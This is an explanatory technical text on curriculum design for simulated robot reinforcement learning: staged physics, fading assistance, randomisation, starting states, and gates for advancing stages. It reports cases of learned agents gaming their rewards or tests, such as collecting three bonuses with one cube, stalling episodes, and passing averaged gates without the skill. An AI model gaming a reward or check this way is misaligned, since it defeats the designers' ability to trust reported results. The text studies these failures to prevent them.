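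Their gravity schedule may be partly to blame, because *ManipTrans* does not publish its own and they had to choose one. They started with zero gravity and made the shortfall from 9.81 m/s² shrink exponentially. An exponential curve cannot reach zero, so the shortfall needs a small positive end value. If that value was 0.01 m/s², half of gravity returned in the first tenth of the schedule and 97% by the midpoint. The schedule also ran on a timer, so gravity kept increasing even while the policy was failing.

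### Fading assistance forces

*DexMachina* helps the policy with virtual springs and dampers that pull the object along its recorded path, leaving gravity and friction unchanged. At first, the object follows this path whatever the hands do, so under the task reward alone, the best strategy would be to keep the hands out of the way. Mandi and colleagues therefore also reward the policy for copying the human hand's movements and for touching the object in the same places. The springs weaken by a constant factor each time the recent average of every reward term is above its threshold. Once their strength falls to 0.01, the program sets it to zero.

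The team tested four robot hands on seven recordings, with five random seeds for each combination. All tests were in simulation. With few exceptions, policies trained with fading springs did better than policies trained on the same rewards without them, especially on the four longest recordings. For each run, the team evaluated the saved policy with the highest task reward. Anyone copying this procedure should consider only policies saved after the springs have reached zero, because the springs produce much of that reward early in training.

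Mao and colleagues give the robot two kinds of help, one after the other. In the first stage, the robot can reach through the table, down to a virtual surface 30 cm below the real one. The virtual surface rises by 10 cm each time the success rate passes 70%. They include this surface because a robot with unlimited freedom could learn a bad habit, such as lifting the object with its arm instead of its gripper.

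In the second stage, the table is solid again and the policy can push the object sideways with a virtual force. The force works only when the gripper is close enough to the object and moving at a similar velocity. These conditions tighten with each success, but the force does not weaken. With the published settings, it still works with the gripper up to about 60 cm from the object when the stage ends. It then disappears, so a policy that still relied on it would face a sudden change.

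The team tested the effect of each stage on the hardest task, picking up scissors with an Allegro hand. Without the virtual force, the policy got stuck in a local optimum. Without the passable table, it learned more slowly and reached a lower reward. A real arm also successfully replayed movements that the full method had produced in simulation. In one test it pushed a box to the edge of the table and gripped it, and in another it tilted the box against the arm's base. These tests show that the movements are physically possible, but not how well the policy would react to errors.

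### Whether the policies relied on the help

Mao and colleagues report the clearest sign of reliance. When the table became solid, the robot kept following its earlier policy and often tried to push through the surface. They do not report how often this happened or how long it took to stop. They use the observation to justify the virtual force, which gives the policy another way to make progress. Mandi and colleagues likewise describe performance falling as gravity returned, but do not measure what the policy was relying on.

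At every stage, the designer could run a simple test by comparing the same policy's success with the help switched on and off. If the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts with the help and 30% without, it has not yet learned the task. The gap should close before the help ends. If it does not, the policy may still learn the task during the final stage, but the designer should not assume this.

Work on walking and jumping robots uses more safeguards against reliance. *ZEST* (2026) applies a force and torque to the robot's torso to keep it near a recorded movement, but caps this assistance below full strength so that the policy does not overfit to the modified physics. *HuMBLE* (2026) follows the same rule, and both reduce the assistance as the robot tracks the movement better. *EFGCL* (2026) reduces its assistance in small steps as the success rate rises, and also gives the policy the timing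 of the force within the movement.

*FootQuery* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to cross difficult ground while a virtual support holds up its pelvis with limited force. Before lowering the force limit, the program measures how much support the robot would have used without a limit. The limit drops only if this amount averaged below 80% of the next limit in 90% of recent episodes, and at least half the episodes ended without a fall. The reward penalises use of the support, and a final schedule lowers the limit to exactly zero. All tests take place without the support.

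*Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) plots the success rate during backflip training and marks the point at which the assistive force becomes negligible, so readers can see whether the policy still succeeds without it. The policy succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts. Studies of robot hands could easily add such a plot.

### Varying the physics

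Tightening the physics leaves the agent training on one final setting, which may be wrong. Domain randomisation instead trains it on many settings, typically by drawing new values for friction, mass or motor strength at the start of each episode. But if the ranges for these values are wide from the beginning, the agent may fail too often to learn anything.

In 2019, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation, the self-widening form described earlier, to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Training began with fixed parameters. Later methods have combined this idea with relaxed physics. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the friction coefficient of the fingertips starts in an unrealistically high range, between 2.5 and 3.0, and ends between 0.3 and 1.2. Every ten control steps, the range moves 1/2048 of the way towards its final position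 if the robot is reaching more than 55% of its goals, and moves back by the same amount if it is reaching fewer than 54%.

Randomisation works against exploits that need a particular parameter value. Suppose a hand can wedge an object between two fingers in an unrealistic way whenever friction is above 1.0. The exploit returns 1.5 when it works and nothing otherwise, while the intended grasp always returns 1. In the final friction range, the exploit works in only 22% of episodes and returns 0.33 on average, which is less than the intended grasp. In the early stages, however, friction is always above 1.0, and with the schedule just described the exploit returns more on average until about 81% of the way through. A designer should therefore look for such exploits before the range has finished widening, while the agent still has time to learn something else.

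This protection weakens if the policy has access to the current friction. It can then use the exploit in the 22% of episodes where it works and the intended grasp in the rest, for an average of 1.11. Policies often have this kind of information in training. Abuelsamen found that 54 of 113 methods for robot hands train a policy on information that a real robot cannot sense, which can include friction and mass. About half of these then train a second policy to imitate the first using only cameras and joint sensors. The second policy is not given the friction but may be able to estimate it from how the object moves. Engineers should therefore count exploits separately for different parts of each parameter's range, because an average over the whole range can hide an exploit that the policy uses only in some conditions.

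Randomisation does little against faults present at every setting. *ManipTrans*, for instance, simulates each object as its convex hull at every level of gravity and friction. The false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced to very small triangles would remain if only mass or friction varied. Randomisation can then make an exploit relatively more attractive, because wide ranges make the intended grasp less reliable and leave the exploit unaffected.

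To deal with a fault of this kind, a designer has to vary or repair the part of the simulator that contains it. Training on several versions of the collision shapes may stop a policy from relying on one false surface, and training in two physics engines may stop it from relying on a solver error that only one of them has. Neither method helps if every version or engine has the same fault. Testing beyond the training ranges is also useful. *ZEST* reports how success changes at two levels of randomisation stronger than the one used in training. A steep drop in success just outside the training range suggests that the policy depends on values inside it, although skills that don't exploit the simulator also fail when conditions become hard enough.

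### An example of a staged schedule

The schedule below is illustrative, and no study has tested it. A robot hand must lift a 200-gram block from a table and hold it at a target height. The assistance is an upward force on the block, no greater than the stated limit.

| Stage | Contact stiffness, share of final value | Gravity | Assistance limit | Check to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 m/s² | 0.3 N | 80% success, with no more overlap than a scripted grasp under the same physics |
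| 2 | 100% | 2.5 m/s² | 0.3 N | 80% success, counting only episodes with less than 2 mm of overlap |
| 3 | 100% | 9.81 m/s² | 0.3 N | Same as stage 2, and success falls by at most 10 percentage points with the assistance off |
| 4 | 100% | 9.81 m/s² | 0 | Same as stage 2 |
| 5 | 100%, with friction and mass varied | 9.81 m/s² | 0 | Same as stage 2 at both ends of each range, and similar success in a second physics engine |

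Each stage changes one kind of physics, so if a policy suddenly fails, the designer knows which change to examine. The change should be gradual within each stage. Contact stiffness changes first so that the policy has as little time as possible to learn a grasp that relies on overlap. The assistance can never lift the block by itself. Its limit is 60% of the block's weight in the first stage and 15% under full gravity.

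If the policy fails a check, the designer can return to the previous setting and tighten the physics more slowly. If the policy still fails the same way, the intended grasp may not be possible under the final physics. The designer can test this by scripting the grasp in that simulator.

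## Staging tasks and starting states

A designer can also keep the reward and the physics the same and change what the agent practises. The agent can learn one part of the task first, or begin its episodes in states where the task is almost finished. Both methods are meant to make the intended behaviour common before the agent finds an exploit.

Suppose a task takes four steps, and an untrained agent gets each step right one time in ten. If it starts from the beginning, it completes the task in 0.01% of episodes. The intended skill started at the same rate in the earlier worked example, where the agent tried the exploit 100 times as often. If three of the steps are already done when the episode starts, the agent succeeds 10% of the time, which makes the skill ten times as common as the exploit. Shorter episodes also leave less time to find the exploit by chance. The advantage shrinks if the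 exploit is also close to the goal, as when a peg can slip through the soft wall of its hole.

### Working backwards from the goal

Reverse curriculum generation chooses such starting states automatically. Florensa (2017), in *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents*, explains it with a simulated robot arm that has to slide a ring down a peg. The arm earns a reward of 1 if the ring reaches the bottom and 0 otherwise, and random movements almost never get it there. Rewarding the arm for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg gave it something to learn from, but the resulting policy smashed the ring against the peg. The reverse curriculum therefore keeps the simple reward and changes where episodes begin:

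1. The designer supplies one state in which the task is complete.
2. The program takes random actions from that state and stores the states it passes through as possible starts.
3. The agent trains on episodes from these starts, with at least three episodes from most of them.
4. The program estimates the success rate from each start and discards those below 10% or above 90%.
5. It takes random actions from the remaining starts to find new ones, adds some starts that passed the test in earlier rounds, and returns to step 3.

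The limits in step 4 exclude starts from which the agent cannot learn. If every episode from a start succeeds, or every one fails, the advantage defined earlier is zero. With three episodes, the measured success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so in practice a start needs at least one success and one failure to pass. The older starts in step 5 keep the agent from forgetting how to finish from starts it has already mastered.

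In simulation, the method learned the ring task and a harder one, in which the arm inserts a key, turns it, pushes it further in and turns it back. Standard algorithms without a curriculum learned neither. Florensa argues that a plain success reward is less likely to produce unwanted behaviour than a hand-shaped one, and the smashed ring supports this. But the argument applies to faults in the reward, not the simulator, and an agent still receives a success reward when it succeeds through impossible physics. Florensa observes that the final policies use contact with the peg and the lock to guide their movements. He regards this as a strength, but it would be a weakness if the simulated contacts were wrong. He leaves transfer to real robots for future work.

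Working backwards from the goal could itself teach an exploit. In a simulator with faulty contacts, random actions might push the ring sideways through the peg. The program would store the ring's new position as a nearby start, and the agent could learn to return by the same impossible route. The stored position would look normal, so the designer should log overlap between the ring and peg during the random movements as well as in the states they produce.

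### When a gradual progression fails

Moving the starting state away from the goal in small steps does not always work. When Tang and colleagues tried it on peg insertion in IndustReal, the robot succeeded less often than one trained without a curriculum.

The simple version began each episode with the bottom of the peg 10 mm below the top of the hole and raised the starting height in stages, up to 10 mm above the hole. The agent stopped progressing once the peg started above the hole. Tang and colleagues think it had probably overfitted to a partly inserted peg. The walls of the hole guide a partly inserted peg, so the robot mostly has to push. When the peg starts above the hole, the robot must first find the opening, and the simulation also shifted the peg sideways at random. The last few millimetres of the progression therefore changed the task much more than the earlier ones.

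Their alternative, the sampling-based curriculum, shows the agent the whole range of heights from the start. It draws each starting height at random between a lower limit z_low and a fixed upper limit of 10 mm above the hole. After each episode, run in many simulated copies at once, it adjusts the lower limit according to the average success rate:

- above 80%, z_low rises by 5 mm
- below 10%, z_low falls by 3 mm
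- otherwise, z_low stays the same

Since z_low begins at 10 mm below the top of the hole, half of the first episodes start above the hole. The share rises to two thirds after one advance and 100% after two. The easy starts give the agent early successes, and the hard ones keep it from settling on a policy that can only push.

The team tested each version on five random seeds, with 1,000 trials per seed. Engagement means the peg at least partly entered the hole.

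| Training | Full insertion | Engagement | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum, always 10 mm above | 66.8% | 89.2% | 10.7 mm |
| Simple progression | 32.4% | 46.0% | 18.2 mm |
| Sampling-based curriculum | 88.6% | 96.6% | 3.8 mm |

The engagement figures support the team's explanation. After the simple progression, the robot missed the hole in more than half of the trials. When it found the hole, it finished the insertion about 70% of the time, close to the 75% for the agent trained without a curriculum. So it had learned to push about as well as that agent but was much worse at finding the hole. All three versions used the simulation-aware policy update, which discourages overlap. The comparison measures task success, not how often each version exploited the simulator.

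*Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (Anca, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure, in which an agent was trained to stack three cubes with a simulated arm. The first stage rewarded it for placing one cube, the second for two and the third for all three. Each stage ended when the agent succeeded in 90% of recent episodes. At first, the cubes always had to be placed in the same order, so the agent learned only about the red cube in the first stage. When the second stage began, it could no longer place even the first cube, and accuracy on the full task was still 0% after 30 billion steps.

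Anca and colleagues then chose a new stacking order at random for every episode, so that the agent practised with all three cubes from the first stage. Accuracy reached 90% after 21.5 billion steps. Staging accounts for only part of that accuracy, because an agent trained without stages reached 81%. That agent was also rewarded for each cube in turn, but its episodes ended only when all three were in place.

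In both experiments, the early stage worked once it included some of what the later stages required. But the agent may then find an exploit early, as it may when trained on every task at once. The designer can check for this by running an untrained policy from the hard starts and counting how often the exploit occurs.

### Teaching separate skills first

Some tasks have no convenient state near the goal. A football match has none because the opponent moves and the robot can fall over at any time. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran et al., 2023) instead divided the task by skill, for a 51 cm humanoid with 20 motorised joints playing one against one.

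In the first stage, the team trained two separate policies in simulation. One learned to get up from the ground, with the help of key poses the team designed by hand. The other learned to score against an untrained opponent, in episodes that ended if the robot fell. In the second stage, a new policy learned the whole game by playing against earlier copies of itself. Through a process called distillation, the team also steered it towards the get-up policy's behavior when the robot was on the ground and the scoring policy's behavior when it was upright. The steering stopped once the new policy's performance passed a set threshold, so that it could improve on the two earlier policies.

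Without the separate skills, the robot either moved by rolling on the ground or learned to stand upright but never to score, depending on the exact set-up. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the rolling as a local optimum. The staging probably prevented it in two ways. The scoring policy could not earn anything by rolling because a fall ended the episode, and the get-up policy gave the final agent a better option than rolling after a fall. The team did not count how often either outcome occurred, and neither necessarily relied on a simulator error.

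Tests on the physical robot give some evidence that the final policy did not depend on faulty physics. In a drill where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it scored in 35 of 50 simulated attempts and 29 of 50 real ones. Compared with the simulation, the real robot walked 13% faster, turned 11% more slowly and took 28% longer to get up. If any of these movements had depended on an exploit, performance should have dropped more. The real robot also performed a fast turn on the corner of one foot, which could easily be mistaken for an exploit on video.

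Haarnoja and colleagues report that the two-stage approach transferred to the real robot better than training from scratch. They also varied the simulated physics and pushed the robot at random during training. They consider both important for the transfer, so the 29 goals do not measure the effect of staging alone.

The teachers may also have had a lasting effect on the final policy, which walked in many different ways but got up in much the same way each time. The team suggests that steering the policy towards the get-up skill could have caused this, even though the steering had stopped. If a teacher had learned an exploit, the final policy could inherit it in the same way, so each teacher needs the same checks as the finished agent.

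A first stage can also leave out the part of the simulation that is hardest to trust. To train a robot arm to pick up and place parts, Tang and colleagues first trained it to reach target positions in empty space and then fine-tuned the policy with objects present. This was more efficient than training from scratch, and the policy could not learn a contact exploit in the first stage because the arm had nothing to touch. They still trained the insertion policies from scratch.

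More recent football robots follow a similar order. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares three robots that had the same shooting stage. Before it, one learned football movements, one learned to copy human movements in general, and one had no earlier training. The robot that had learned football movements shot more accurately and reliably than the other two and moved more like a human, so both having an earlier stage and the skill it taught mattered. Human-like motion is less likely to rely on violent contact, but the comparison did not test for exploits.

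Teaching skills first can also leave gaps. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) points out that under the usual order, humanoid soccer robots practise walking only while approaching the ball, so they learn only the walking commands that the approach needs. A robot that learns from one example kick also tends to keep that style, and an earlier system trained this way favoured its right foot and did worse at targets far to the side. The paper's method trains a specialist for each of several kicks, including backward and weak-foot ones, and then merges them into one policy.

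### How the order changes the final behaviour

A curriculum would be a poor tool for avoiding exploits if the order of training affected only how fast an agent learns. In *Curriculum is more influential than haptic feedback when learning object manipulation*, Ojaghi, Mir and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order also changes the behaviour an agent ends with. They simulated a three-fingered hand that reached down to a ball on the ground, lifted it by 25 mm and rotated it. The hand had no camera, and it could feel the forces on its fingertips in only half of the trials.

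An earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum Is More Influential Than Haptic Information During Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the reward at each time step as

r = c_R · θ̇ − c_L · |z − z_d|

where θ̇ is the ball's speed of rotation, z is its height and z_d is the target height. With both skills rewarded, c_R was 0.51 and c_L was 0.49. Setting either one to zero removed the reward for that skill. Each trial lasted 2,000 episodes of ten seconds, and the reward changed halfway through. The team ran 60 trials for each order, with and without touch.

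| First half | Second half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Both | Learned rotation less efficiently |
| Rotation | Both | Learned lifting less efficiently |
| Both | Both | Learned both early, then changed little |
| Both | Rotation | Rotated better, lost some lifting |
| Both | Lift | Lifted better, lost some rotation |

The first three orders are the fairest comparison because they all end with the same reward, yet they produced different behaviour. Performance levelled off within about 250 episodes of each change of reward, so the differences were not simply due to stopping training too early.

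The agents that began with rotation alone earned reward for rotation in all 2,000 episodes, yet they ended up rotating the ball less than agents that had started with both rewards, even those that earned nothing for rotation in the second half. The ball starts on the ground, so the rotation-first agents may have learned to turn it there without gripping it, which would be of little use once the ball also had to be in the air. Ojaghi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it resembles what happened with the peg that started inside the hole.

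Touch had a smaller and less consistent effect. It improved lifting for agents that began with lifting alone but reduced it for those rewarded for both skills throughout. With a cube instead of a ball, agents without touch earned clearly less reward, so the result may not hold for more awkward shapes. Two of the five orders also end with a different reward, which would change the behaviour whatever the order, and this makes the claim in the title easier to support.

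These experiments show that an early training stage can have a lasting effect on behaviour, and a curriculum against exploits relies on such effects. They do not show whether any of the behaviours were exploits. All the trials ran in MuJoCo, where the team restricted the ball to one plane and damped its motion to keep the simulation stable. A simulated hand could learn to depend on that damping, and only a test without it, or on a real hand, would reveal this.

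The team also found that an agent adapts faster if training updates become larger again after the reward changes. In the order that ended with lifting alone, successful agents took about 250 episodes to adjust when the update size was reset at the switch, 450 when it kept shrinking steadily, and 1,000 when it was constant. A designer who sees an old habit persist into a new stage should check this setting before blaming the curriculum.

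### New stages can open new exploits

Anca and colleagues' cube-stacking experiments show that a curriculum can itself create exploits. In a second version of their curriculum, the time limit grew with the number of cubes, from 50 steps for one cube to 150 for three. With this version, the agent learned two forms of reward hacking.

The arm used a single cube to collect all three bonuses meant for placing three different cubes. The arm could collect each bonus only once, but the program evidently did not require a different cube for each.

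The other hack appeared in the second stage, where an episode ended as soon as two cubes were in place. The arm placed the first cube correctly, then used the second to push it away, which kept the episode going. In the first stage, placing one cube had ended the episode, so the arm could not stall this way.

Anca and colleagues attribute the stalling to how their program collected data. It gathered a fixed number of steps before each update, so if the arm finished early, the remaining steps came from a new episode. A new episode begins with the cubes far from their targets, and the reward penalises that distance. Suppose the agent loses 4 points per step at the start of a new episode but only 1 per step by stalling. With 40 steps left, it loses 120 more points by finishing than by stalling, so it will stall unless the reward for finishing is larger than that. The next episode's penalties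 should not count towards the finished episode's return. If the team's explanation is right, a designer should also check that the learning algorithm keeps episodes separate.

The team responded by increasing the bonuses for placing each cube and for completing the task. This made finishing worthwhile, but when the bonuses were too large, the arm threw the cubes towards their targets without building a tower. Larger bonuses would also increase the reward for collecting all three with one cube. Tying each bonus to a particular cube, and giving it only while the cubes below are still in place, would fix that hack more directly.

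Throwing can appear for other reasons too. *Hierarchical Tactile-Based Control Decomposition of Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Tasks* describes a simulated robot hand that held an object without support from the palm, so almost any exploratory movement dropped it. Some agents learned to throw the object towards the target, which earned reward quickly but gave up the larger reward for holding on to it. Many researchers avoid this problem by starting with the object resting on the palm or another surface, but the paper reports that methods that work with palm support could not learn the task without it. A designer who uses supported starts therefore has to remove the support in stages and watch for throwing while doing so.

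Changing the time limit between stages was unnecessary for the cubes. With two cubes and 3 billion training steps, agents reached 90% accuracy when the limit stayed at 100 steps and 67% when it grew from 50 to 100. Anca and colleagues did not report how often either hack occurred, so it is unclear whether the constant limit also made the hacks rarer.

Later stages are risky partly because they change the rules and partly because the agent is more skilled. An agent that cannot yet place a cube cannot discover that one cube can earn three bonuses, so finding no exploits in the first stage is weak evidence that the second has none. Before each stage, the designer should repeat the earlier comparison of finishing and delaying, using that stage's reward and its rule for ending episodes. The comparison should include repeating a step that has already earned a reward. After the stage begins, the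 designer should watch the highest-scoring episodes again, because the earlier detectors cover only exploits that someone has already seen.

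## Deciding when to move to the next stage

A gate compares a statistic from recent episodes, such as success rate or average error, with a threshold. The statistic is a proxy for a skill, much as a reward is a proxy for the intended task, so an agent can meet the threshold without having the skill. The next stage then starts from whatever behavior the agent learned instead.

### A gate that never refused

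Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, documents such a failure in detail. Bora trained one policy for a simulated humanoid (1.91 m, 69 kg) in four stages, starting with standing and later adding faster walking, fast arm movements and leg movements copied from a reference. Training took about 14 hours on a laptop. This single-author case report used one random seed and no physical robot, so it shows that these failures can occur but not how common they are.

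One of the reference movements was to stand on one leg and lift the other. A curriculum enlarged this movement by one step whenever the average joint-angle error was below 0.25 radians, or about 14°. The logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the curriculum advanced seven times, at intervals of 41 to 44 training iterations. A rate limit of about one advance every 42 iterations kept it from going much faster. But the robot had not learned to lift its leg. The hip missed its target by 59°, and both feet stayed on the ground. A rule against falling did not help, because the robot was least likely to fall with both feet down.

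### How an average hides a failure

Let e_j(t) be the error of joint j at step t. For J joints and a motion of T steps, the gate's statistic is

ē = (1 / JT) · Σ_j Σ_t |e_j(t)|

Suppose one joint misses its target by e* during a share ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. The miss adds ρT · e* to the sum, which becomes ρe*/J after dividing by JT. The other errors add at most ε to the average, so

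ē ≤ ρe*/J + ε

A gate that requires ē < τ therefore passes every failure of this kind with

e* < J(τ − ε)/ρ

Bora calls this effect dilution. With 10 joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians and a miss that lasts 30% of the motion, one joint can be wrong by up to 10 × 0.25 / 0.3, or about 8.3 radians, and still pass the gate if the others are perfect. That is more than a full turn (6.3 radians), and no hip can miss by that much, so this gate could not reject any failure of that length in the hip alone.

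A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. If the 59° hip error lasted for 30% of the motion, it added only about 0.03 radians to the average error, and ordinary errors in the other joints added at least as much. A threshold low enough to catch the hip error would also reject a robot that lifted its leg properly but tracked the rest of the motion slightly less accurately.

Other averages hide failures in the same way. A robot hand that must average 90% success across ten objects can pass even if it always fails on one of them or succeeds on that one only through an exploit.

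### Measuring the skill itself

Bora's first remedy is to use the peak error, which is the largest error at any step among the joints that the motion moves. The program takes this maximum for each episode and averages it over episodes. The leg lift would have scored at least 1.03 radians, four times the old threshold, however small the other joints' errors were. Peak error is more sensitive to brief, harmless spikes, so its threshold usually has to be looser than a threshold for the mean error.

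The gate should also test the outcome. For the leg lift, Bora requires the force between the raised foot and the ground to stay below 1 newton for a minimum share of the swing, and the foot to reach a minimum height. A robot standing on both feet cannot meet the force condition. The test depends on the simulator reporting contacts correctly, so a task such as grasping also needs an overlap limit.

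*S2M-Trek* (2026) combines several such tests for a wheeled, legged robot that balances balls on a plate. The curriculum adds a ball only when six statistics all meet their thresholds at once: episode length, the balls' distance from the edge, time in dangerous states, balls going over the edge, error in forward speed, and error in turning. The thresholds loosen as the number of balls grows, and those for safety and motion loosen together so that the policy cannot improve one by giving up the other. The paper plots all six statistics against their thresholds, so readers can check every move to the next stage.

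A gate with many strict conditions may be impossible to pass. Bora at first required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing. When the robot played back the reference motion, the foot was in the air for about 59% of the swing at full size but about 30% at half size. The threshold suited the final movement but was probably out of reach in an earlier stage. Bora therefore recommends playing back the reference at every level before training and setting the threshold no higher than the reference's score. A policy might do better than the reference, so a failed playback does not prove that a level is impossible, but the check takes only one run.

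Sometimes an agent fails because the movement it is asked to learn is flawed. Bora's hand-written leg lifts respected every joint limit but put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, so it could not have balanced. Seven changes to the reward, starting states and exploration each improved the quantity they targeted, but none got the foot off the ground. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° reduced the offset to 0.02 m, and the foot stayed off the ground throughout when the corrected motion was played back.

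### Checking that the gate can refuse

A gate that passes the agent at every check provides no information about whether the agent has the skill. Bora explains that a decision that never varies has zero entropy, and therefore zero mutual information with the agent's competence. With seven promotions in a row, the gate was equivalent to a timer. Bora recommends logging how often the gate blocks promotion and treating the curriculum as unvalidated if the gate never does.

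If an agent never fails the gate, the gate may be too easy, but the agent may also be learning quickly. A more direct check is to run the gate on policies known to lack the skill, such as one that stands still or an older one that uses an exploit. If any of these passes, the gate needs changing before training starts.

The threshold should also be higher than a shortcut can score. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language-model network to decide which of two points on a graph could be reached from a third. The training was supervised, so there was no reward to hack, but naming either of the two points without using the graph gave 50% accuracy. Moving to the next stage required 90%, so a model that relied on this shortcut stalled. The team removed the shortcut by hiding the two points in 75% of the training examples.

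### Luck and time limits

Even a good test can pass a weak policy by chance. Suppose a policy succeeds 75% of the time and needs 80% to move to the next stage. With 20 test episodes, it passes a single test about 41% of the time. With 200 episodes, it passes about 6% of the time, but if training stalls and the test is repeated 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is still around 70%. Requiring several passes in a row makes it very unlikely that a weak policy will advance by chance.

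Gatmiry and colleagues compared three gates in otherwise identical runs. Requiring 90% accuracy once finished the curriculum in 49 epochs (passes through the training data), with a final accuracy of 91.8%. Requiring 98% once took 69 epochs and gave 98.5%. Requiring 90% five times in a row took 103 epochs and gave 99.9%. Stricter gates took longer, but their models had properly learned each level before moving on. However, repeating a test doesn't correct a biased statistic, and the agent would have passed the leg-lift gate five times in a row as easily as once.

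Some curricula also move on after a maximum time. *STAGE* (2026), a method for training language models on several preferences, adds a new preference once the current ones are stable or the stage reaches its maximum length. This limit keeps training from staying in one stage indefinitely, but an agent that advances because of it has not passed the stage's test. The log should record which condition ended each stage. In a curriculum meant to prevent exploits, returning to the previous stage when time runs out is safer, because the next stage may make the exploit available before the agent has the skill.

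The last stage can also make the agent worse. In one run in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), a language model's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 52% to 45% over 100 updates after it started training on them. None of the three runs improved at that level, so the model selected from each run was one saved during the previous stage. The selection rule ignored gains of about one percentage point or less, which could have been noise.

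### Evaluating without exploration noise

The random noise that a policy adds to its actions during training can produce the outcome a gate tests for. In Bora's leg-lift training, the logged foot height was 61% to 69% of its target, but the policy did not lift the foot at all when the noise was off. The noise changed the ankle's target angle by about 40°, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised its centre. The foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight.

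Bora evaluates the policy's average action, without noise, and counts foot height only when the contact force is below 1 newton. Averaging over more episodes with noise would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely. Testing for exploits both with and without noise is worthwhile. The finished robot will act without noise, but the policy learns from noisy episodes, so training can still reinforce an exploit that appears only with noise.

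The timing of a test can distort its results too. Bora measured how well the robot recovered from pushes by resetting many copies together and pushing them all after the same delay, so every copy was at the same point in its stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. When Bora varied the delay over one second, longer than a full step cycle, stronger pushes knocked over more of the walking robots, as expected, with 3% falling at 0.5 m/s, 27% at 1.0, 35% at 1.5 and 47% at 2.0.

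Another script reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. This was misleading because 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction. Claiming that a robot withstands pushes from every direction requires the result for the worst one.

### When the logged results improve and the behaviour does not

For walking on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist because the settings came from a different robot that turned with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit in every step, but this was not visible in the logged results. The policy had an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected policy. It would therefore have done better than the corrected policy on a gate based on reward or falls.

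Since the reward did not include the waist angle, any small advantage from turning the waist was enough to push it all the way to its limit. Bora's final version gives the robot a target waist angle and rewards it for following that target. The twist came from a fault in the reward and was not necessarily a simulator exploit, since a real robot might also walk that way.

A reward can also penalize small errors too little. Bora's robot earned exp(−(c − v)²/σ²) for matching its actual velocity v to a commanded velocity c, with σ = 0.5. When commanded to stand still, it crept forward. At 0.2 m/s it still earned 85% of the maximum reward, so it would have advanced to the next stage if the threshold had been 80%. Near zero, the lost reward grows with the square of the speed, so it was small enough that even a slight balance advantage from stepping forward outweighed it. Adding a penalty proportional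 to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

The log of physical quantities described earlier should also include the range of every joint and the share of time it spends at its limit, to help catch faults like the twisted waist.

### Losing the curriculum on restart

Training often stops and restarts between stages, and the curriculum level can be lost when it does. The level is a variable in the simulation, while the saved file normally contains the network's weights and the optimiser's state. Bora's speed curriculum had reached 1.7 m/s, but it restarted at 1.0 m/s in the next stage and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations. The average terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5 at the same point. The robot then got no practice at skills it needed only at the higher levels, and an engineer could easily mistake better scores on the easier tasks for progress.

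The remedy is to save the curriculum level with the weights. According to the release notes for ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for training agents in simulated worlds, training now resumes at the current lesson, and the option to set the lesson by hand is gone. A curriculum can have other state to save, including randomisation ranges, adaptive reward weights and recent success rates. If an assistance force resets to its starting strength, the policy may start relying on it again.

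Reward is a poor way to compare policies while a curriculum is running. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had to switch off their terrain curriculum to compare training settings, because better policies moved to harder terrain and so earned less reward. Policies from different stages therefore need to be compared under the same fixed conditions.

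### Forgetting earlier skills

Each stage changes the network that holds the earlier skills. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GaitSpan* that a curriculum does not by itself preserve what an agent has learned, and that failures or biases from early stages can affect later ones. Forgetting earlier skills can also reduce the return from the intended behaviour until an exploit earns more.

How much an agent forgets varies widely. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), agents learned one simple navigation task and then another without revisiting the first. Their score on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.27 and 0.12 in three runs. Agents that learned four tasks and kept all their recorded experience still forgot much of one task, the same one in every run. An average score over the four tasks would have partly hidden that loss.

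*RL's Razor* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that language models that learned a new task by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities and forgot less than models that learned it from worked examples. But *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) finds that language models can lose the ability to solve problems they had mastered even within one reinforcement-learning run, with no change of task. Because the evidence is mixed, a designer has to measure forgetting in each project.

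Continued practice on earlier levels is the simplest protection against forgetting them. In Rudin and colleagues' curriculum, a simulated robot moves up a level when it walks off the edge of its patch of terrain, and down when it covers less than half the distance its commanded speed requires. Robots that complete the top level go back to a random one, partly to prevent forgetting. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) also sends a fixed share of all restarting robots to random levels, so every level is used throughout training.

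If the early stages had relaxed physics, such as weak gravity or soft contacts, repeating them unchanged would also preserve habits that work only under those conditions. The designer should bring back the earlier tasks but run them under the current physics.

Other methods protect a skill more directly. Lin and colleagues freeze a walking policy and train additional networks on top of it for running. An and colleagues raise the reward for lifting a box again after their robots have learned to put it down, because the two motions are opposites and keeping both in a single policy is difficult.

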